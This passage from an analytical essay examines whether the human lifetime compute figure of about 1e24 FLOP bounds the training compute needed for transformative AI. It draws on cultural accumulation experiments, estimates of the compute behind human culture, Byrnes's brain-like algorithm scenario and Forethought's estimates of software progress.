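Chains of people can also change what they pass on. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Cornish and colleagues in which the first participant tried to memorise random sequences, and each later participant tried to memorise what the previous one had recalled. Later participants remembered more, but Cornish and colleagues also found that the sequences had become more structured, so the material had adapted to human memory. Children may learn language so quickly partly because thousands of generations of children before them dropped whatever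 was too hard to learn.

Cook and colleagues then tried to reproduce cultural accumulation in AI agents that learn from rewards. The agents had three tasks:

- predict the digits of a fixed sequence
- find goals in the right order on a 7-by-7 grid, while seeing only the nine squares in front of them
- find a short route through a set of cities without knowing where all of them are

Each new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation, but the chance that this older agent was visible fell steadily to zero during the new agent's life. Agents received rewards only for their own performance, so they had to learn when copying was worthwhile.

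On all three tasks, a series of generations did better than one agent with the same total experience. On the digit task, when each generation trained a new network from scratch, the second generation outperformed a single agent that had trained for as long as five generations. Cook and colleagues think the long-lived agent settled too early on a mediocre strategy. Resetting part of its network also helped, and combining resets with generations worked best.

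In this experiment, culture made better use of the same total experience. So part of the benefit of generations comes from starting again with a new network, which a company can do without simulating a society. But the tasks were tiny, and the researchers chose the best agent of each generation for the next generation to learn from. On the city task, most of the gains from training new networks came in the first two generations. We can't tell from these results how much computation culture saves in learning physics.

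### How much computation went into human culture?

We can set a ceiling by supposing that everyone who ever lived did a full lifetime of computation and that all of it was necessary. Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives a total of about 117 billion births. Rounding this down,

1e11 people × 1e24 FLOP = 1e35 FLOP

This is 11 orders of magnitude above the lifetime figure and 6 below the evolution anchor's 1e41. It is also slightly above the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, 3e34.

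Many of these people died as children. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) reports that in almost every past society researchers have studied, about a quarter of babies died in their first year and about half of all children died before adulthood. The number of births is also uncertain. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), a personal research project, estimates 66 billion. It rejects the usual estimate, which assumes that people lived only 10 to 12 years on average for most of history, because it found no evidence of any population that lived such short lives for long.

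We can avoid both problems by counting years lived, which depend only on how many people were alive at each time. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *the funnel of human experience* (2018) estimates 1.65 trillion years of human life since 50,000 BC, half of them after 1309. Then

1.65e12 years × 3.2e7 seconds per year × 1e15 FLOP/s ≈ 5e34 FLOP

*A timeline of human experience* gets nearly the same number of years but mentions another estimate, 3.2 trillion years, which would bring the total back to 1e35. Early deaths therefore lower the ceiling by at most about half, because many people who survived childhood lived well past 32.

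It matters far more that most thought added nothing to culture. People spent most of their time farming, cooking, talking and sleeping. They also duplicated work, as when people in several parts of the world independently invented farming, and they forgot much of what they had discovered. Any one scientist uses only a small part of what was left. If one hour of thought in 10,000 contributed something she needs, the total falls to 5e30 FLOP. That fraction is a guess, but any reasonable guess would lower the ceiling by several orders of magnitude.

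For science alone, we can count researchers. UNESCO estimated that the world had about nine million full-time researchers in 2018. Eukaryote Writes Blog cites a claim that 90% of all the people who ever earned a PhD are alive now, so the number who ever worked in science is probably not much larger than nine million. Ten million complete lifetimes, including childhood and time off, come to 1e31 FLOP.

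| What we count | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Saying aloud every word a child hears or reads by 18 | 8e22 |
| One person to age 32 | 1e24 |
| Ten million researchers, whole lives | 1e31 |
| Everyone who ever lived | 5e34 to 1e35 |
| Evolution anchor | 1e41 |

These totals cover only what happened in people's brains. When a bridge collapsed or a crop failed, people learned things they might never have worked out by thinking alone. A machine that had to rediscover everything would need those experiments too.

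### Does training on text pass culture on to AI?

But nobody has to repeat this computation to use its results. A student can learn calculus in a year without repeating the centuries of work that led to it, and AI systems can learn the same discoveries from text that people have written. Training Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the lower estimate for everyone who ever lived. Much smaller training runs have produced models that write fluent English and do arithmetic.

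This seems right for anything people have written down clearly, and it removes most of the reason to raise the training requirement towards 1e35 FLOP. Pope goes further and argues that if we understand why human abilities took off, and the same cause doesn't apply to AI, we shouldn't use human evolution to forecast AI progress at all. Kulveit doubts that we understand the cause well enough. He points out that human genes have had about ten thousand generations to adapt to life with culture. So children may be born with abilities for learning from people that a network has to get some other way.

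People also know things that they have never written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. Everyone he studied who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, rather than working only from published papers. A model that learns from papers misses this unwritten knowledge, and it also misses most failed attempts, because papers leave them out.

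Companies can fill some of these gaps with video, recordings of people at work, and examples from paid experts. The problem is also smaller for Cotra's virtual worker than for a surgeon, because remote workers leave a record of much of their work on a computer. For other skills, the model has to practise. Ten years of practice takes a human brain about 3e23 FLOP, so even a model that needed 1,000 times as much would use less computation than Grok 4's training run. But the model would also need somewhere to practise, with access to things like laboratory equipment or patients, which computation alone doesn't provide.

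Internet text is also poor teaching material because it doesn't respond to the learner's mistakes. A model is trained on the next page whether or not it learned the last one. Later training partly makes up for this, since people or other models grade the model's answers. It is unclear how much compute better teaching would save. The moderate benefit of school tutoring suggests that it wouldn't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. But tutored pupils have already had years of help from parents and teachers, and a model starts with none, so better teaching might help a model more.

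Too much good teaching could even be a problem. Cook and colleagues let some of their agents practise with an expert to prepare them to learn from one another. If the expert was too accurate, the agents came to depend on copying and made less progress over later generations. A model that learns to predict human text is also learning to copy. It can get the results of past discoveries this way, but to transform science it would have to make new discoveries, and the text doesn't contain the computation needed for those.

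### Does the machine have to match one adult or a whole society?

The lifetime anchor takes one adult as its target, but one adult can't transform the economy. Karnofsky describes transformative AI as systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. That is the work of a whole research community. Some of what a community knows may not be in any one member's head. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review of work on animals, people and machines, discusses cases in which knowledge exists only in the group. For example, nobody could build a modern computer chip alone from raw materials.

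If many copies of one trained model do the work, as Cotra imagined, training has to produce only one capable worker. Adding copies takes more compute to run them but no extra training. A million copies, each running at the brain's speed, need 1e21 FLOP/s, which would take 2.5 million H100s at 40% of their top speed. If the 200,000 processors that trained Grok 4 were all H100s, they could run about 80,000 copies.

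Identical copies would still lack the variety of a real community. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* attributes large innovations mostly to luck and to new combinations of existing ideas, and copies with the same training may all have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. A developer could train them in different specialities. Suppose a community needs 1,000 specialities and each takes a person ten years to learn after a common education that ends at 22. People have to repeat the common part, but a developer can train one model that far and copy it, so

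training compute = 7e23 + 1,000 × 3e23 ≈ 3e26 FLOP

This is 300 times the lifetime figure but still less than Grok 4's training compute. Multiplying it by 1,000, Cotra's correction for the inefficiency of 2020 methods, gives 3e29 FLOP, which is below the short-horizon anchor's median. Requiring a whole community instead of one person therefore raises the estimate by 2 or 3 orders of magnitude, much less than the 11 orders of magnitude between one lifetime and the ceiling.

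The specialists would also have to share what they discover. A model doesn't carry what it learns in one conversation into the next, so its discoveries would be lost, much as an animal's are when it dies. But copies of a model can write notes for one another, as people do, or a developer can train the next version on what those copies discover.

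## Is the human figure a lower bound, or proof that cheaper training is possible?

People use the lifetime figure to support two claims that seem to contradict each other. One is that a developer should expect to need more than 1e24 FLOP to train transformative AI. The other is that 1e24 FLOP is enough. Both can be true, because the first is about methods that engineers know and the second is about any method at all:

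least compute with any method ≤ 1e24 FLOP ≤ least compute with known methods

People learn to do science with about 1e24 FLOP, which proves that it can be done with that much compute. The minimum needed is therefore no more than about 1e24 FLOP, given the learning algorithm, innate prior and surroundings that a child has.

The right half is a forecast. Cotra expected engineers to need more compute than the brain does, and so far they have, since xAI used 500 human lifetimes' worth of compute on Grok 4 without making it transformative. But the human figure is only a soft lower bound, because the least compute needed with known methods falls as researchers find better ones, and it could one day drop below 1e24 FLOP.

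A safe upper bound requires a high estimate of the brain's speed, while a safe lower bound requires a low one. Carlsmith thought it less than 10% likely that matching the brain takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s, so for about 90% confidence the upper bound has to be 1e30 FLOP. A low estimate of 1e13 FLOP/s gives a lower bound of 1e22 FLOP. The usual figure of 1e24 FLOP is a central estimate, so it isn't safe as either bound.

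### One bridge can't tell us the fewest bricks

Carlsmith's bridge comparison in the Open Philanthropy summary applies to the existence proof. Counting the bricks in the only bridge you know shows how many are enough, but not the fewest possible, because you have studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building.

He also notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of compute is enough than that it is necessary. One working design is enough to show the former, but showing that the amount is necessary would mean ruling out every design that uses less compute, and nobody has done that for intelligence. More accurate measurements of the brain therefore can't turn the lifetime figure into a strict lower bound.

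Even the claim that 1e24 FLOP is enough is an estimate, because the brain is more like Carlsmith's steel bridge than his brick one. Carlsmith was also estimating the compute needed to run a brain, and he warned that creating and training such a system would be a substantial further challenge. The lifetime figure accounts for training by counting 32 years of operation, but this works only if 1e15 FLOP/s covers the changes in the brain that allow it to learn.

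On narrow tasks, known methods already need much less than 1e24 FLOP. AlexNet learned to classify photographs with 5e17 FLOP, one two-millionth of the lifetime figure. The soft lower bound applies to learning the whole range of things an adult can do. It might not hold if a system could transform the economy with a much narrower range of skills, for example by doing only AI research.

### Could the minimum be much lower than 1e24?

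A brain does many things that a remote worker's job doesn't require, such as running a body, keeping it balanced, and reacting to hunger and danger. But even if these took up half of the brain's computation, leaving them out would lower the minimum only from 1e24 to 5e23 FLOP. Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex contains 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so a system that didn't need to see would probably save at most a tenth of the compute.

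People also spend little of their lives on focused study. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes points out that the smartest 15-year-olds are much better programmers than most adults, and that they haven't spent every minute learning. Fifteen years of brain activity comes to about 4.7e23 FLOP. Studying for 1,000 hours a year for 20 years takes 7.2e7 seconds, during which the brain performs 7e22 FLOP, a fourteenth of the lifetime figure. But a machine couldn't skip everything people learn outside study, because children already know how to talk and how objects behave when they start school.

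A larger saving would have to come from a better way of doing the brain's work. Byrnes gives the example of a ring of 30 neurons that a programmer could replace with a sine function. If simulating the brain's 1e11 neurons takes 1e15 FLOP/s, simulating one neuron takes 10,000 FLOP/s and simulating the ring takes 3e5 FLOP/s. Calculating a sine takes perhaps 20 FLOP. A hundred calculations a second would be plenty for a rhythm like breathing, so the program would need only 2,000 FLOP/s, 150 times less than the simulation.

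The total saving depends on how much of the brain engineers could replace in this way. If they could make a fraction f of its computation 150 times cheaper, then

remaining computation = (1 − f) + f ÷ 150

Replacing half of the brain's work would only halve the total, and replacing 90% would cut it about ninefold. A hundredfold reduction would require replacing 99.7% of the work, including the work of almost all the circuits that learn. So the sine-wave example gives little reason to expect a correction factor far below 1.

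Byrnes has a better argument for that. Chips are about 7 orders of magnitude faster than neurons, although they do fewer things at once. A fast machine can simulate a slow one that does many things in parallel, but not the other way around. Engineers can therefore choose from the algorithms a brain runs and also from ones it could never run.

In the discussion of his post, Byrnes guessed that a computer would need less than one FLOP for each signal across a synapse, once engineers had adapted the algorithm to chips. At about 1e14 signals a second, the lifetime figure would be below 1e23 FLOP. He stressed that he didn't really know and was otherwise content to use Carlsmith's central number.

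### What if somebody worked out the brain's algorithm?

Byrnes's scenario assumes that people come to understand a brain-like algorithm very different from deep neural networks, and that nobody builds TAI by another route first. He puts the price of training TAI in this scenario at less than $10 million. He also thinks it plausible (more than 25% likely) that developers would have mature, industrial-scale training systems within ten years of understanding the algorithm.

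His $10 million target follows from the existence proof. In 2020, that sum bought about 1e24 FLOP, so the scenario required a correction factor of 1 or less. At the H100 rental price used earlier, it buys about 6e24 FLOP, so the algorithm could now use six times as much computation as a brain and still meet the target.

A childhood also takes time, and cheap computation doesn't necessarily shorten it. DeepMind trained AlphaStar with 1e23 FLOP in 14 days. On the same hardware, 1e24 FLOP would take 140 days, and the learner would have to go through its experience about 80 times faster than real time. If a brain-like algorithm couldn't run faster than real time, one training run would take decades.

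AI Impacts' comparison of brains with supercomputers suggests that communication could be a problem, because the supercomputers of 2015 couldn't quite pass signals around as fast as a brain does. Byrnes replies that the comparison assumes almost every signal travels between chips. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres wide, most signals would stay within one chip. He estimates that traffic between chips would be about 1,000 times lower than the comparison implies.

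Developers usually save time by training on many examples at once, but Byrnes wasn't sure how far that would work for a brain-like learner. He imagined ten copies of a model that knows as much as an eight-year-old. For an hour, one reads about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, and a third builds a virtual sandcastle. He asked whether engineers could then combine everything the copies learned into one model, as they routinely do in a similar way with neural networks. Some lessons have to come in order, since a child must learn multiplication before exponents. Byrnes therefore expected parallel learning to shorten the thirty years, but couldn't estimate by how much. One reader replied that animals can't split into copies and merge again, so the way they learn isn't evidence that their learning algorithm rules it out.

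Another reader asked why anyone should expect people to work out such an algorithm before reaching TAI by another route, when so much effort was already going into the alternatives. Byrnes answered that he was arguing only for what follows from his assumptions. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he does distinguish understanding the algorithm from the much harder task of understanding the whole brain. He doubts that scientists will soon explain how every part of even the simplest worm's nervous system works, but he thinks engineers could copy a learning algorithm without that level of detail.

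### How Forethought uses the figure

Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by a correction factor to estimate a training requirement. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, does the reverse. It assumes a training requirement and divides by the lifetime figure to estimate how much better software could get:

room for improvement = training compute of a human-level system ÷ lifetime figure

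*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note, compares a future GPT-6 with human lifetime learning, which it puts at 1e24 FLOP. It assumes that GPT-6 will be as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-2, which would take about 1e29 FLOP of training, and that each FLOP GPT-6 performs will be as useful as one in a human brain. GPT-6 would then have needed 100,000 times as much training compute as a person for the same usefulness, so better software could reduce training compute by at least 5 orders of magnitude.

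This step relies on the existence proof. The rest of the estimate goes beyond it, by asking how much better than a human a learner could be. Davidson and Houlden list the possible gains in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*:

| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a brain-sized learner | 10 to 100,000 times |
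| Spending all the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The low ends multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude (OOM) and the high ends to about 14. Davidson and Houlden set their upper limit at 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some of the categories may overlap. Adding the 5 OOM needed to catch up with people gives a total of 9 to 15 OOM. Forethought uses the midpoint, 12, which would be equivalent to having a trillion times as many processors.

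The first row of the table contributes the most, but it has a serious problem. Davidson and Houlden treat a brain as a network with 1e14 parameters that sees one data point a second, or 1e9 in thirty years. The usual rule for language models is about 20 tokens per parameter, which would require about two million times more data. By that rule, a smaller model trained on more data should do equally well with much less compute.

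We can check this with Besiroglu and colleagues' formula for a language model's loss. It predicts the same loss for a network with 1e14 parameters and 1e9 data points as for one with about 3e8 parameters and 7e9 data points. Training the smaller network takes about 1.2e19 FLOP, which is 4.7 orders of magnitude less compute than the larger one needs. This is close to the 4.5 that Besiroglu calculated for Forethought.

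But GPT-2 had more parameters than that and learned from a similar or larger amount of text, and it couldn't do an adult's job. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with 5.9e23 FLOP, about as much as this calculation gives for a brain, and divided the compute between model size and data almost as the formula recommends. If the formula described brains, Chinchilla should have been far more capable than a person.

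Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain might follow a completely different curve. The brain may still have too little data for its size, since no animal lives long enough to study for thousands of years. But nobody knows the brain's curve, so a gain of 10 to 100,000 times is close to a guess.

According to Davidson and Houlden, the gains beyond human learning are gains in ability with the same compute. They expect the possible reductions in the compute needed for the same ability to be much smaller. Subtracting 12 orders of magnitude from 1e29 FLOP therefore doesn't give the compute needed to train a human-level system. The result would be 1e17 FLOP, which is less than AlexNet used. Nor can their estimate be used to work out how far below 1e24 FLOP the minimum lies.

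### Was 1e29 FLOP a good guess for GPT-6?

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so we can now compare the assumption with a real system. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the training run took 90 to 120 days on 100,000 processors and cost an estimated $500 million to $1 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, these were Blackwell processors, the generation that Nvidia sold after the H100. Each has a top speed of about 2.5e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If OpenAI achieved 40% of that,

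1e5 processors × 1e15 FLOP/s × 90 to 120 days ≈ 8e26 to 1e27 FLOP

Using 8-bit arithmetic could double the total. Astra's training compute was therefore probably around 1e27 FLOP, a hundredth of what Forethought assumed. At this speed, the same processors would need about 32 years to perform 1e29 FLOP. The press reports may be wrong about the hardware, and OpenAI may have done some of the training elsewhere, but even if the true total were ten times higher, it would be only about a tenth of Forethought's figure.

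Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects the next model to need 400,000 processors, according to Infobae. Those would provide about 4e27 FLOP over the same period. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that chip supply could allow training runs of 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP by 2030. So 1e29 may be a reasonable guess for the end of the decade, but it was too high for the model that OpenAI called GPT-6.

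Replacing 1e29 with 1e27 reduces the gap between AI and human learning from 5 orders of magnitude to 3, and Forethought's midpoint from 12 to 10. This assumes that Astra does as much useful work per FLOP as a person. Huang says that artificial general intelligence has arrived, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI only simulates facets of human behaviour, according to Tom's Hardware. If the first system to match people's useful work per FLOP takes more compute than Astra, the gap will be larger.

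Davidson and Houlden had already used a lower number, 1e28 FLOP, for a system that could automate AI research. This gives a gap of 4 OOM, which they widened to a range of 2 to 6. The range is wide because the brain's speed is uncertain. For the same training run, a brain speed of 1e13 FLOP/s gives a gap of 6 OOM, and 1e17 FLOP/s gives 2.

### Is early childhood already efficient?

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, discusses the same limits to software progress. A reader objected that the paper overestimated the room for improvement. He thought that children spend at least a tenth of their first decade building a basic model of the world, and that evolution has heavily optimised at least the first couple of years of this. If so, better schooling would do little to reduce the total learning needed.

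A tenth of a decade is one year, during which a brain performs about 3e22 FLOP. If nobody could reduce the compute needed for that year's learning, better teaching could cut the total by a factor of about 30 at most. In the table, relevant material and better teaching together cut it by a factor of up to 3,000. So this is a good objection to the hope of training a human-level system with much less than 1e22 FLOP.

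The objection weakens Forethought's estimate less, because that estimate concerns what a learner could achieve with compute fixed at 1e24 FLOP. If the early years required a fixed 3e22 FLOP, they would use only 3% of that, and the rest could still go to better learning. Davidson also replied that the objection doesn't address the brain's shortage of data. Another reader doubted that most valuable learning happens so early, and thought the years from 2 to 7 and from 13 to 25 mattered more.

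Critics can also cite past efficiency gains as evidence against very large future ones. Davidson and Houlden note that Epoch AI found a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2, but no clear examples of much larger gains. One reader answered that Epoch AI had measured reductions in the compute needed for a fixed ability, where Forethought expects less room for improvement. The reader also offered transistors as a precedent, since their cost fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson agreed that the first point weakened the historical objection. He thought transistors were a less useful precedent because they started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas Forethought is asking how far engineers can go beyond the brain.

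### What does the existence proof show if nobody can copy the prior?

A child starts with a human brain and grows up among people. If engineers can't supply an equivalent starting point, the compute they need is

total compute = compute to find a prior + compute to learn with it

The human example limits only the second term. Engineers could probably find a prior with far less than evolution's 1e41 FLOP, but we can't infer how much less from childhood learning. Scientists have sequenced the human genome, so in a sense we have a copy of the prior, but nobody can run it because a genome works only inside a cell that builds a body and a brain.

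The search would be easier if the prior were mainly a general method of learning. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that learning algorithms transfer well to new subjects, even though trained networks often don't. AlphaZero's algorithm can master both chess and Go, but a network trained on chess can't play Go. If this is right, researchers could develop a learning algorithm on tasks that are easy to test on a computer and then use it for other work.

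Forethought treats people as proof that an algorithm can learn from as little data as a person does, but it is unsure whether anyone will train a network from scratch that efficiently. It has more hope for other approaches, such as letting a trained model learn from its prompt or having it generate practice material from a small amount of real data. Both start from a model whose training has already used a lot of compute. They could let the model learn each new skill with very little compute, perhaps less than a person needs, while the total including that earlier training stays far above 1e24 FLOP.

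### Why there is no date

The human brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but this evidence was just as strong when Turing proposed his child machine in 1950, and it doesn't get stronger as we get closer to discovering how to build one. The hardware has changed since then. Before training runs reached 1e24 FLOP, a developer who knew the right algorithm might still have lacked the compute to use it. Now the missing pieces are the algorithm, the prior and the right experience, and we can't work out from the brain's speed how long it will take to find them.

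We could try to get a date by assuming steady progress with existing methods. Suppose that training TAI with today's methods would take 1e27 or 1e29 FLOP. The time until better algorithms reduce this to 1e24 depends on the rate:

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Starting from 1e27 | Starting from 1e29 |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold every year | 6 years | 10 years |
| 1.5-fold every year | 17 years | 28 years |
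| Halving every 42 months | 35 years | 58 years |

The fastest rate is Epoch AI's estimate, and the slowest is Cotra's for the lifetime anchor. The middle one is a sceptic's guess at how much of the measured progress would apply to much larger models. Using any of the three means assuming that progress continues at the same rate until networks learn as efficiently as people, and nobody has shown that it will. Under Byrnes's assumptions, existing methods might never reach that efficiency, and a new algorithm might then reduce the compute needed all at once.

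Forethought expects AI systems to do much of the search. It thinks the first systems to match human AI researchers will still need far more data than people do to learn something new, and will catch up only late in a period of rapid progress driven by AI research. In that case, the soft lower bound would hold for the first TAI, and training with much less compute would come later.

The existence proof is more useful for predicting what would happen after the right algorithm is discovered. At the speed estimated for Astra's training, 100,000 Blackwell processors perform 1e24 FLOP in 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours, so a developer with the algorithm wouldn't have to wait for better hardware. But to finish that quickly, a single learner would have to get through 32 years of experience in three hours, so the run could take much longer if the algorithm can't learn from many experiences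 at once.
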